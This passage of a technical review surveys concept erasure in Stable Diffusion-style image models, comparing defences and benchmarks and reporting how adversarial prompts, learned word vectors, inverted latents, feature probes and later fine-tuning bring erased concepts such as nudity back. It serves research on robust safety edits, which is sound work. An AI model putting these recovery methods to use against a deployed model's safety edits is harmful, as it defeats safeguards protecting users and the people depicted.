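Four methods from 2023 and 2024 use this scheme in different ways. Receler leaves the original weights alone and inserts small adapters after the cross-attention layers. Its inner step learns adversarial prompts, and its outer step trains the adapters to remove the concept for those prompts too. A penalty discourages the adapters from changing parts of the picture that the attention maps don't link to the concept. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, neither P4D nor UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style from Receler,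 but both recovered violence in more than 85% of attempts. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) left methods with detachable parts out of its comparison because adapters like Receler's and SPM's can be removed.

RACE fine-tunes the U-Net and reduces computation by reusing one noisy picture throughout each inner search. Yin and colleagues found that it reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity from 80% with ESD to 47%. The attack succeeded 21% of the time against AdvUnlearn, which draws a new noisy picture for every adjustment. AdvUnlearn's better search is a likely reason for the gap, but the two methods also change different parts of the model.

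AdvUnlearn replaces the concept's name in the erasing loss with the adversarial prompt from the inner step, and trains the text encoder instead of the U-Net. Every prompt passes through the encoder, so a correction there takes effect before the prompt reaches the U-Net. The encoder also has about a seventh as many parameters as the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a developer can reuse the hardened encoder in other models with the same text encoder. To protect quality, the second term of the outer step penalises changes in the predictions for prompts about everyday objects.

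As with DiffQuickFix, someone with a downloaded copy can put the original encoder back, so AdvUnlearn suits a hosted service better than an open-weight model.

STEREO first alternates between erasing the concept and searching for inputs that restore it, and lists the inputs it finds. It then erases the concept in a single round of fine-tuning against the whole list. The loss pushes away from the listed inputs and towards an anchor concept, which limits the damage to ordinary pictures. The side effects of the earlier erasing matter less because those rounds are only meant to expose weak points.

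### Which inputs each defence resists

*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods at erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using STEREO's test set-up of two prompt attacks and concept inversion.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Concept inversion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 74.7% | 90.3% | 90.5% | 94.7% | 14.13 | 31.33 |
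| ESD | 3.2% | 43.2% | 35.8% | 86.3% | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| UCE | 20.0% | 70.5% | 35.8% | 70.5% | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| MACE | 6.3% | 41.9% | 5.3% | 66.3% | 13.42 | 29.41 |
| RECE | 4.2% | 53.1% | 9.5% | 46.3% | 14.90 | 30.94 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.1% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 15.84 | 29.27 |
| STEREO | 1.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 15.70 | 30.23 |
| BARRIER | 3.2% | 37.9% | 16.8% | 13.7% | 16.61 | 30.39 |

(The paper gives ESD and UCE identical FID and CLIP scores, which may be a copying error.)

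AdvUnlearn stopped almost every adversarial prompt, yet concept inversion succeeded against it as often as against MACE, which had no adversarial training. AdvUnlearn had trained against prompts, which are made of entries from a fixed vocabulary. Concept inversion uses a learned word vector, which can lie anywhere in the space between and beyond those entries, and AdvUnlearn's training left most of that space untouched. STEREO had trained against learned word vectors, and it resisted prompts as well. Miksa and colleagues remarked that low attack success rates were to be expected from methods optimised directly against these attacks.

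Erasure trained to resist adversarial prompts works best against the kind of input it was trained on. Even STEREO's advantage covers only text inputs. Li and colleagues showed that searching over the starting noise, without changing the prompt, can also bring back concepts that STEREO erased.

The figures also depend on who runs the test, so those from different papers are not comparable. Most of the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/95, so the test probably used 95 prompts, in which case 4.2% would mean four of them. Yin and colleagues used a different set of 142 prompts and found that about 30% of attempts with P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against STEREO, and about 20% against AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn resisted UnlearnDiffAtk better than STEREO in both studies, but both methods did far worse in Yin's. The order changed only on Ring-A-Bell, where about 17% of attempts succeeded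 against AdvUnlearn and 8% against STEREO. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against ESD in 43% of attempts in one study and 80% in the other.

BARRIER did fairly well against concept inversion without adversarial training. It first records the activations that images of the concept cause in a layer, and marks out the region they occupy. The erasing loss, which is based on SalUn's, can then act freely inside this region. A penalty limits how far the layer's output can move at every point of the neighbouring regions, not just at sampled points. The method calculates this using arithmetic on whole ranges of numbers. Miksa and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers what the model keeps, not how completely it loses the concept. Strong updates inside the region may explain the low success rate of concept inversion, but the paper's result is for a single concept, and BARRIER remained much weaker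 than the adversarially trained methods against adversarial prompts.

### AEGIS

Most erasure methods start from a single word. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to its synonyms. After ESD erased "nudity", the model's noise predictions for "nudity" and "naked" had moved far from the originals, but those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" had moved little. The researchers guessed that adversarial prompts lie near the centre of this group of words, and that erasing a word towards the edge leaves the centre largely unchanged.

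AEGIS therefore searches for two vectors. One is an adversarial input, as in AdvUnlearn. The other, written c′, replaces the concept's name in the formula for the target, and the search for it minimises

‖e(x, c′) − e′(x, c)‖² + ‖e(x, c′) − e(x, c)‖²

where c is the concept's name. This keeps c′ close to what the name produces both in the edited model and in the original one. The training target is then ESD's, with c′ in place of c:

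target = e(x) − η[e(x, c′) − e(x)]

AEGIS limits how far the weights move from their original values, correcting an erasing update only when it would carry them farther away. It uses no list of prompts to preserve, because no small list can represent everything that Stable Diffusion learned. For example, if the weights have moved by (1, 0) and the next update would add (3, −1), the 3 would take them farther in the same direction. At full strength, the correction removes the 3 and leaves (0, −1). AEGIS adjusts this strength during training, because applying the full correction from the start interferes with erasure.

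Li and colleagues tested all methods in versions that change the U-Net, which puts AdvUnlearn at a disadvantage. On nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 they found:

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 100% | 100% | 83.1% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| ESD | 87.9% | 73.2% | 69.7% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| AdvUnlearn (U-Net version) | 80.1% | 64.8% | 59.9% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
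| SalUn | 19.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 33.62 | 0.287 |
| STEREO | 45.8% | 14.1% | 7.0% | 18.27 | 0.286 |
| AEGIS | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 17.43 | 0.303 |

AdvUnlearn's U-Net version was little better than ESD, which supports its developers' choice to train the text encoder instead. Most of AEGIS's gain comes from the new target. Without it, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate rose from 8.5% to 52.1%. AEGIS was less effective on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where P4D still recovered nudity in 35.9% of attempts. All three tests in this comparison use prompts, so they don't show whether AEGIS would resist a learned word vector.

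### What robustness costs in image quality

In the comparison by Miksa and colleagues, adversarial training made ordinary pictures slightly worse. FID rose from 14.13 to 15.84 for AdvUnlearn and 15.70 for STEREO, and the CLIP score fell from 31.33 to 29.27 and 30.23, respectively. AEGIS raised FID by 0.73 in its developers' tests. These losses are small compared with the collapse of UCE after 500 erasures, but erasing some concepts does more damage. When Yin and colleagues erased garbage trucks, RACE raised FID from 14.05 to 26.13, while AdvUnlearn raised it only to 14.62.

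A low attack success rate means little without these measures. When Yin and colleagues removed the term in S-GRACE that preserves other concepts, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell to zero, but FID rose to 87.27 because the model no longer produced coherent pictures. When they increased the number of adversarial inputs in each round from eight to 16, the success rate fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%, while FID rose from 15.01 to 15.96.

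Both quality measures use everyday captions, so they hardly test concepts close to the erased one. Chatthee and colleagues argue that methods such as STEREO preserve everyday subjects fairly well but damage close relatives of the target, such as Will Smith after the erasure of Barack Obama. They blame the erasing step rather than the search, because the step's loss, taken from earlier methods, puts no firm limit on how far the concept moves. Their replacement stops pushing the concept's keys and values away from the originals once they differ enough, and penalises the model if those keys and values lose too much of their similarity to a generic concept such as "person". It could replace STEREO's second stage.

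## Side effects, and how success is measured, from 2024

After a successful erasure, the model no longer produces the target, keeps its other abilities, and still leaves the target out when users rephrase the request or search for a way around the change. Early papers checked for the target with an automatic detector, usually a nudity detector on the I2P prompts or a classifier for styles, objects or famous faces. They checked the model's other abilities with FID and the CLIP score on everyday captions, and many did not test whether rephrased requests or deliberate workarounds could bring the target back. From 2024, several groups built benchmarks to cover these gaps.

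### What the usual scores miss

The I2P prompts are a weak test for nudity because few of them lead to it. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) noted in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* that a nudity detector gave a probability above 50% to only 2.8% of the images generated from I2P prompts. They had a language model write about 10,000 new prompts for each concept. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced unsafe images for 64.7% of the new prompts, against 33.9% for I2P. Among the removal methods tested, Safe Latent Diffusion left the fewest unsafe images on I2P (16.0%), but Receler left the fewest on the new prompts (27.2%, against 33.9% for Safe Latent Diffusion).

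A detector-based test can also count a broken model as a success. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Erasure or Erosion?* that a model producing only black images would get a perfect score. Sometimes even the unmodified model appears to lack the concept. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *EMMA*, a benchmark of 206 concepts published at the CVPR conference in 2026. When they requested brand logos by name, their detector found no logo in 57.3% of the images. When they described celebrities without naming them, the unmodified model failed to draw the right person 96% of the time, so almost any erasure method would pass that test.

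FID compares the overall statistics of thousands of images, so it barely changes when a model loses one concept. If 100 of 30,000 captions mention a banana, a model that can no longer draw bananas gets one image in 300 wrong. In tests by Moon and colleagues, erasing artists' styles with MACE slightly improved FID, from 13.20 to 13.09. After the same erasures, the share of images that correctly showed closely related concepts fell from 69.8% to 46.9%.

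The CLIP score understates severe damage, because even a bad picture has some similarity to its caption. EraseDiff, one of the methods that Komaei Koma and colleagues tested, left the model almost unable to draw a single requested object. The model's CLIP score on harmless prompts fell by only 43%, while a score based on questions about the content of each picture fell by 93%.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

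To measure what else a model loses, researchers need to know what each picture should contain. For *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), Zhang, Fan and colleagues took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and used commercial software to convert every photograph into 60 styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images and trained a classifier to recognise both style and object. After erasing one style, they could check separately whether the model still produced the other 59 styles and the objects. None of the nine methods they compared was best on every measure. The styles are software effects, more uniform than a painter's work, and the model learned them just before the test, so the results may not carry over to styles that a model learned from the web.

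Moon and colleagues chose 33 concepts that someone might want removed: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten items of intellectual property such as characters, and three kinds of unsafe content. They scored seven methods on six dimensions: removal and image quality, fit to the prompt, damage to related concepts, robustness to prompts in other languages, robustness to adversarial prompts, and computational efficiency. To measure damage, they took the 100 dictionary words closest to each target by CLIP similarity and requested a photo of each.

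| Method | Images still showing the target | FID | Related words drawn correctly | Average rank over all measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 64.9% | 13.20 | 59.2% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.8% | 16.57 | 50.2% | 3.7 |
| Concept ablation | 30.1% | 14.20 | 52.8% | 3.7 |
| ESD | 14.3% | 14.53 | 26.0% | 4.0 |
| UCE | 25.0% | 13.82 | 53.5% | 2.8 |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 32.57 | 13.1% | 5.7 |
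| Receler | 8.6% | 15.19 | 31.6% | 3.3 |
| MACE | 14.8% | 15.30 | 30.6% | 4.9 |

No method was best on all measures. UCE had the best average rank, although it was sixth of seven at removing the target and hardly reduced unsafe content (from 64.7% to 60.3%). The average counts every measure equally, which favours methods that change little.

Erasing one concept can damage others that a person would not think of as related. Erasing Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, cut the share of banana requests that produced a banana from 80% to 20% with ESD and to 10% with Receler. With MACE, the bananas came out in the wrong colour. These figures come from only ten images per word, but images of lemons got worse too, so the methods probably removed the colour yellow along with the character.

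*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, which sorts more than 100 concepts by how they relate to the concept being erased. Some look like it (tiger and cat). Others are artists with similar styles, members of the same group (guppy and goldfish), or things commonly paired with it (sun and moon). The table shows how often CLIP, used as a classifier, recognised the requested concept in the images.

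| Method | Erased object | Similar-looking objects | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

Again, UCE preserved the neighbours best and removed the target least. The styles of similar artists degraded most, so a company that removes one illustrator's style at her request may also degrade the styles of others who never asked. Developers can protect neighbours by listing them as concepts to keep, but when Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added tigers and panthers to the list one by one, cats gradually came back as the neighbours improved.

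EMMA measures side effects separately for random objects and for objects similar to the erased one. The unmodified model drew both equally well, at about 94%. After MACE erased an object, the figures were 91.6% for random objects and 79.4% for similar ones. With ESD they were 87.8% and 74.6%, while ESD's FID improved from 42.85 to 34.81.

### Where a concept ends

These scores depend on which concepts researchers decide should survive. Amara and colleagues wanted tigers to survive the erasure of "cat", whereas Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, wanted cars to disappear along with "vehicle". Their Side Effect Evaluation covers 79 everyday objects in 11 groups, with 64 prompts for each object that vary size, colour and material, such as "a small red wooden car".

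After each of six methods erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced vehicles in 92% to 95% of images, compared with 96% before. The best result was for indoor objects, where the rate fell from 86% to between 57% and 62%. The vehicle result is not surprising, because the methods change what the word "vehicle" produces and "car" has its own text vector. Whether it counts as a failure depends on what the developer meant to remove. Someone who erases "weapons" presumably wants guns and knives gone too, and would have to name them.

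Side effects also depend on which concept replaces the target. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) erased ten concepts with identical settings, changing only the replacement, or anchor. Anchors that overlapped with the target left much of it in place. Unrelated anchors removed it most thoroughly but did the most damage to both nearby and more distant concepts. The best compromise was a concept from the same category that lacked the target's defining features. This agrees with Bui and colleagues' earlier finding about closely related concepts.

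There is no agreed boundary between safe and unsafe nudity to test against. Zhang, Fan and colleagues criticised I2P for lacking an objective criterion for unsafe content. A detector that looks for exposed body parts flags a Renaissance nude, a diagram for a breast examination and a pornographic photograph alike. A method that removes all three therefore scores better than one that still generates the painting and the diagram.

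Komaei Koma and colleagues had a language model rewrite 200 I2P prompts to remove the nudity, so that "a naked man" became "a man". They checked how well each edited model drew the harmless version. UCE's score fell by 1.8%, MACE's by 36.6% and AdvUnlearn's by 64.5%. A user who asks AdvUnlearn's model for an ordinary picture of a person may therefore get something else. The test covers only clothed subjects, so it doesn't show whether a model could still illustrate a medical textbook.

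### Losing the ability to combine things

Erasure can also damage skills unrelated to the target. Saha and colleagues erased an object and then requested it together with another one, for example a blue couch and a potted plant. Before erasure, their judge found the first object's attribute on the second object in 35% of images, because diffusion models often mix up attributes. After erasure, the rate ranged from 52% with UCE to 61% with SPM. Attention maps suggest a reason. When the model no longer drew a wooden bench, the attention for "wooden" moved to the bird in the same prompt, and the bird came out wooden.

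Komaei Koma and colleagues studied this more broadly after erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used two existing tests of whether a model can give objects the right colours, count them and place them correctly, with prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". The table gives results from one of the tests, T2I-CompBench++, for some of their 17 versions. ACE and ResAlign are newer erasure methods.

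| Method | Nudity prompts that no longer produced nudity | Change in ability to combine | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0% | – | 17.87 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | 18.34 |
| ResAlign (version that favours quality) | 100% | −2.8% | 18.49 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | 18.24 |
| Receler | 95.0% | −6.7% | 18.18 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | 17.96 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | 18.82 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | 18.48 |
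| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | 22.97 |

In the robustness tests, AdvUnlearn had stopped almost every adversarial prompt with what looked like small side effects. Its FID rose by only 0.61, but the model lost over a third of its score for combining things. On the other test, GenEval, it lost less (10.2%). It still drew single objects as well as before (93.1% of the time), but its success rate with two objects fell from 35.1% to 19.9%. AdvUnlearn's training protects prompts about everyday objects, which may explain why the model could still draw single objects.

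The researchers describe a consistent trade-off between removing nudity and preserving these skills, but in their own results ACE and ResAlign both removed practically all nudity with little drop in the combining score. The percentages for spatial prompts need careful reading because the unmodified model placed objects correctly in only 3.3% of GenEval images, so a large relative drop there means one or two images in a hundred.

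Wei and colleagues looked for changes in social bias by comparing images of "a person" with images of men, women and several ethnic groups. With ESD, the gap between similarity to men and similarity to women grew from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on the kind of concept erased. They report that ESD also amplified ethnic bias, but in their table the ethnic gaps stay the same or shrink.

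### Results under pressure

An erased object can reappear when a prompt describes it without naming it. Wei and colleagues tested this with prompts such as one about a loyal companion with a wagging tail for "dog". With MACE, the erased object appeared in 1.4% of images when the prompt named it and in 29.5% when the prompt used a long description. The unmodified model produced the object in 76.8% of images from the same descriptions, so the erasure still had a considerable effect. Translating the prompt can also bring back an erased concept. After concept ablation, celebrities appeared in 2.2% of images for English prompts and 12.8% for the same kind of prompts in five other European languages.

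*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared text with two other kinds of input, learned word vectors and inverted latents. An inverted latent is the starting noise from which a model would regenerate a given picture, and editing software routinely uses it. The researchers erased ten kinds of object and measured how often each came back, with and without access to the edited model's weights.

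| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned word vector, no access to weights | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned word vector, with access | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted latent and empty prompt, no access | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latent and empty prompt, with access | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

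Receler's adversarial training protected it against text but not against inverted latents. The latent rows are weaker evidence that a model retains the concept than they look, because the starting noise already encodes a picture of the object, and a model might rebuild that picture without retaining the concept. Testing objects the model had never learned would separate the two explanations, as similar controls did for learned words and memorized pictures. An operator who offers image editing has the same problem either way. Weng and colleagues' remedy adds fresh noise to the part of the latent where the object seems to be, which cut the figures in the last row to between 35% and 54%. Like steering, it runs during generation and leaves the weights unchanged.

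### Erasing many concepts

Most of these tests erase one concept per model, but a company that grants removal requests from artists and celebrities might have to erase hundreds. According to Wei and colleagues, most papers that introduce a method test 7 to 20 concepts in total.

Interference grows with the number of erasures because concepts share directions in the text space. Suppose 100 erased concepts have text vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and a concept k that should survive has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to each. Erasing one of them barely affects k. But 100 × 0.1² = 1, which means that k consists entirely of pieces of the erased vectors:

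k = 0.1(c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₀)

Suppose the text vectors of 100 erased concepts are at right angles to one another, and another concept's vector k is the sum of all 100, each multiplied by 0.1. A key or value matrix that sends every erased concept to the same anchor output v must send k to 0.1 × 100v = 10v, so nothing of k's original output remains. Adding k to the list of concepts to keep cannot fix this, because no matrix can preserve k's output and also send all 100 erased concepts to v, so the edit can only compromise. Real text vectors are not at right angles. Painters' names have much in common, so each edit also acts on whatever the names share.

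Erasing concepts one after another adds a second problem. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, it preserves outputs that earlier rounds have already damaged.

The best measurements are still those for UCE. Its FID stayed close to the original model's with 10 and 100 artists erased, but was much worse by 500. FID barely changes when a model loses a concept similar to an erased one, so the figures for 10 and 100 probably understate the damage.

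Results also depend on which concepts a developer erases together, and in what order. Amara and colleagues scored images of similar-looking concepts for freedom from distortions, where a higher score means fewer distortions. The score was 71.9% when they erased a concept alone, 78.3% when they erased it with its synonyms, and 71.4% when they erased it with unrelated concepts. Saha and colleagues erased 63 variants of one object, such as "red couch" and "large couch". The models still drew couches when all the variants were erased at once, but erasing them one by one worked much better. Erasing one by one only improves removal, though, and each extra round could further damage other concepts.

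### How reliable the judges are

Almost every figure above comes from software that identifies what a picture shows, and its accuracy varies with the kind of concept. Moon and colleagues cite 98% for the celebrity detector they used. For characters and styles they used a vision-language model, which was right on labelled pictures 83.2% of the time for characters and 82.5% for styles. Another model did slightly better on characters (85.1%) and worse on styles (76.1%).

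The judge's errors are probably mostly misses. It detected the erased character in only 2.6% of Receler's images, so it can't often detect characters that aren't there. If it misses 17% of the images that do show the character, a measured rate of 33% corresponds to a true rate of about 40%.

Styles are the hardest to judge. Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings. It recognised the style of 85.4% of real paintings but only 56.7% of images from a Stable Diffusion model trained on the same collection. A low score for an erased painter can therefore mean that the classifier would have missed the style even without the erasure. A classifier reached 98% on generated images in styles that the researchers had made with software.

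Several judges can agree and still be wrong in the same way. The four that Saha and colleagues used usually agreed to within two or three percentage points. Results can differ far more between benchmarks with different settings. In EMMA, MACE raised the share of images in which a detector recognised other celebrities from 78.7% to 89.9%, but in the CASE comparison it cut that share by almost half.

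Few of the benchmarks include human judges. Amara and colleagues showed 11 people from their own institution 50 pairs of images of concepts that the edits should have left intact. Each pair had one image from the original model and one from a model edited with UCE or AdvUnlearn. Most preferred the original model's images for overall quality and for having fewer distortions, even against UCE, the method that had done best at preserving neighbouring concepts.

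## Whether an erased concept is still in the weights, from 2024

Most tests of erasure check whether the concept appears in finished pictures. If an erased model draws a sofa when asked for a dog, it may be unable to draw dogs, or it may only have stopped responding to the word. The second explanation is possible because a diffusion model produces a tidy picture even when the prompt is a random string of letters. Which explanation is right matters most for open-weight models, whose users can change more than the prompt.

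### Avoidance and destruction

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, proposed two accounts of what an erasure method might do. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects the prompt's influence but leaves the model able to generate the concept. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes images of the concept unlikely whatever the input.

If a method only redirects the prompt, another input should still produce the concept, and the model's other abilities should suffer little. The images that replace the concept should vary, because the prompt has lost much of its influence. If a method destroys the model's ability to generate the concept, no input should restore it, but similar concepts should suffer too. The prompt would still push the model towards the missing concept, so the model should produce a closely related one instead, usually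 the same one each time.

Lu and colleagues compared seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three artists' styles. Five were UCE, RECE, STEREO and the two versions of ESD. The sixth, gradient ascent, raises the training loss on pictures of the concept. Heng and Soh had found that this failed on handwritten digits, but Lu and colleagues stopped after 10 to 60 updates to limit the damage. The seventh, the task vector method, trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original weights the opposite way. If a weight rises from 1.0 to 1.2 in the copy, the method, at a strength of 1.75, changes the original weight to 1.0 − 1.75 × 0.2 = 0.65.

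The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object. The last row gives its accuracy on the concepts that should have survived.

| Test | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | RECE | Task vector | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the concept | 4.4% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Learned word vector | 71.2% | 65.9% | 31.8% | 58.2% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
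| UnlearnDiffAtk | 26.8% | 21.0% | 16.6% | 7.2% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Original model draws first 5 of 50 steps | 42.7% | 37.8% | 32.5% | 36.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Original model draws first 10 of 50 steps | 62.1% | 54.8% | 36.9% | 45.4% | 6.1% | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Added noise, best of 24 images | 21.9% | 30.7% | 27.7% | 13.0% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 71.7% | 60.4% | 52.8% | 52.2% |

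UCE fits the avoidance account well. Its images almost never show the concept when the prompt names it, but a learned word vector brings it back in most images. Gradient ascent stays at 0.6% in both tests, but it also makes pictures of other things much worse. That damage can't explain the whole result, since the model still draws unrelated concepts about half the time.

The images that replaced the erased concept also differed roughly as predicted. Gradient ascent and the task vector method often produced one consistent substitute, while both versions of ESD produced varied images. Lu and colleagues cautioned that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too.

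### Half-finished pictures, gaps and noise

STEREO seems to destroy the concept when tested with text, the kind of input it was trained against. But when the original model runs the first ten steps and the STEREO model finishes the picture, the concept returns in 21.2% of images, compared with 62.1% for UCE.

These figures may partly reflect the original model, because the half-finished pictures carry information from it. The partial pictures alone don't determine the result, since a model trained with gradient ascent finished the same kind of pictures as the concept only 3.2% of the time. But gradient ascent specifically trains a model away from such pictures, so a fairer comparison would give them to a model that had never learned the concept.

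Inpainting, in which the model fills a gap in an existing picture, gave less clear results. A classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the completed pictures, against 77.7% for the unmodified model. But the gap covered only about a fifth of each picture, so the classifier could often recognise the object from the part that was already there. CLIP scores for the filled area alone, which are more informative, were 29.5 for the unmodified model, 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. ESD-u scored lower, and so better, than gradient ascent, which does not fit the simple division into avoiders and destroyers. The task vector method, which had resisted learned words, still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

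The added-noise test puts extra random noise into the latent after every denoising step, so that the process can depart from its usual path. This sometimes recovered a church from models where the word search had failed. The percentages in the table overstate how often a single image shows the concept, because the researchers made 24 images per prompt and kept the one with the highest CLIP score. If each image had a 1.5% chance of showing the concept, at least one in 24 would show it about 30% of the time. Their mathematical argument for the test assumes that traces of the concept remain, so it can't establish that they do.

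Another way to test an edited model is to search for starting noise from which it will rebuild a given picture. Lu and colleagues cite work by Rusanovsky and colleagues that reconstructed removed concepts this way. Like Weng and colleagues' tests with inverted latents, this method gives the model a picture of the concept, encoded as noise.

### Sparse autoencoders

Another approach is to examine the activations inside the network. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes individual neurons hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once:

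features = TopK(W_enc(h − b)), copy of h = W_dec · features + b

Here h is the activation vector, b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps only the largest values. The training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec so that the copy matches h. (Some versions enforce sparsity differently.)

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and fur shifts their activations along (0.6, 0.8) while metal shifts them along (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons respond to both materials, so switching off either neuron damages the representation of both materials. An autoencoder that has learned these two directions encodes an activation of (1.2, 1.6) as two units of fur and no metal. Subtracting the fur direction twice removes the fur without changing the metal component.

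SAeUron, a 2025 method, erases concepts this way by suppressing the relevant features in the U-Net during generation. In tests reported in *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026), it made a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL 73.3% slower. Like other steering methods, it leaves the weights unchanged. Xiahou and colleagues instead use the autoencoder to work out what one cross-attention block should output without the concept, then train that block to produce that output. Their edit is part of the weights and adds no computation during generation. Across four concepts, it raised the rate of successful removal by an average of 36 percentage points over the best earlier method. It isn't meant to withstand later changes to a released model, because they consider those outside the provider's responsibility.

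Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used sparse autoencoders to audit other erasure methods. They trained the autoencoders only on the original model and compared that model's activations for paired prompts, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog. They then looked for features whose response to the cat had weakened after erasure. Without changing the edited model's weights or the prompt, they added the original model's average response on 30 such features back into the edited model.

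They tried this on 13 concepts with each of six erasure methods, and 67 of the 78 combinations had enough suitable images. The table gives the average share of images in which a detector found the erased concept, using the better of two rules for choosing which layers to change.

| Features added to the edited model | Objects | Artists' styles | Characters and logos | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
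| From the erased concept | 68% | 24% | 17% | 66% |
| From a different concept | 4% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Random | 4% | 1% | 1% | 5% |

The controls show that the effect depends on the right features. The added-noise test, limited to one image per prompt, averaged 4% over the same 67 combinations. For styles, adding the average difference between the original model's activations for the paired prompts reached 37%, which was better than the sparse features.

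The researchers call the results exploratory because they had seen some of the test results while settling the design. The effect was much weaker in a new test with the method fixed in advance. After UCE had erased cats, the probe brought them back in 7 of 48 images (15%), compared with 76% in the original experiment. Random features brought back none. In a small trial on FLUX.1-schnell, the probe succeeded in 11 of 48 images and random features in 8 of 48. A detector can also mistake a patch of cat fur for a cat. However, three human raters found the requested cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 pictures made with the probe, compared with 1 of 20 made with random features.

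The probe supplies information from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The recoveries therefore show that the edited model can still turn an internal signal for a cat into a picture of a cat. Shi and colleagues leave open how much of the concept the edited weights retain.

### Concepts that return after unrelated training

More telling evidence came from fine-tuning that was not meant to recover anything. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer erases a concept and someone later fine-tunes the model for an ordinary purpose. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the model further on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. They ran the same test on three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), fine-tuning on pictures of things such as trout,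 roses and lobsters. They also tested the character Iron Man and four kinds of unsafe content.

The table shows how often a detector recognised the erased concept. SDD trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt. SHS, like SalUn, changes the weights that matter most for the concept.

| Method | Celebrities, after erasure | Celebrities, after further training | Objects, after erasure | Objects, after further training |
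|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The researchers called this concept resurgence. After erasure with ESD, training on ten celebrities brought back nearly all of 100 others. Some high final figures, such as SalUn's for objects, mostly reflect poor initial erasure. Iron Man returned less often, in 10% of images after ESD and 37% after EraseDiff. ESD and UCE showed the same pattern for celebrities in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

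The "unrelated" training pictures still came from the same broad category as the erased concepts, so the experiments don't show whether training on landscapes would bring back an erased celebrity.

An erased object also appeared when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car instead of an airplane. This happened for fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts with every method.

#### Which choices mattered

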